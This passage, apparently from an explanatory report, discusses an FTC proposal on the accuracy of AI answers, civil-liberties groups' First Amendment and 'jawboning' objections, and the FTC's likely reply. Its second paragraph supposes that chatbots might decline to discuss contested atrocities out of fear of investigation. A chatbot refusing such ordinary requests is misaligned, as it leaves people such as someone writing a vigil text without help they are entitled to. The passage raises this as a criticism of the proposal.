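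In a joint comment with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, EFF (2026), a digital rights group, urges the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The three organisations argue that it would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. They also warn of "jawboning", in which officials threaten enforcement to get companies to change what they publish. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, not editorial judgment.

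Even if the agency never brought a case, the proposal could strengthen the incentive for collateral censorship by making disputed answers riskier for companies. A company worried about an investigation could have its chatbot decline to discuss contested atrocities and tell users so. That would satisfy a rule against deception, but the person writing a text for a vigil would still get no help from the chatbot.
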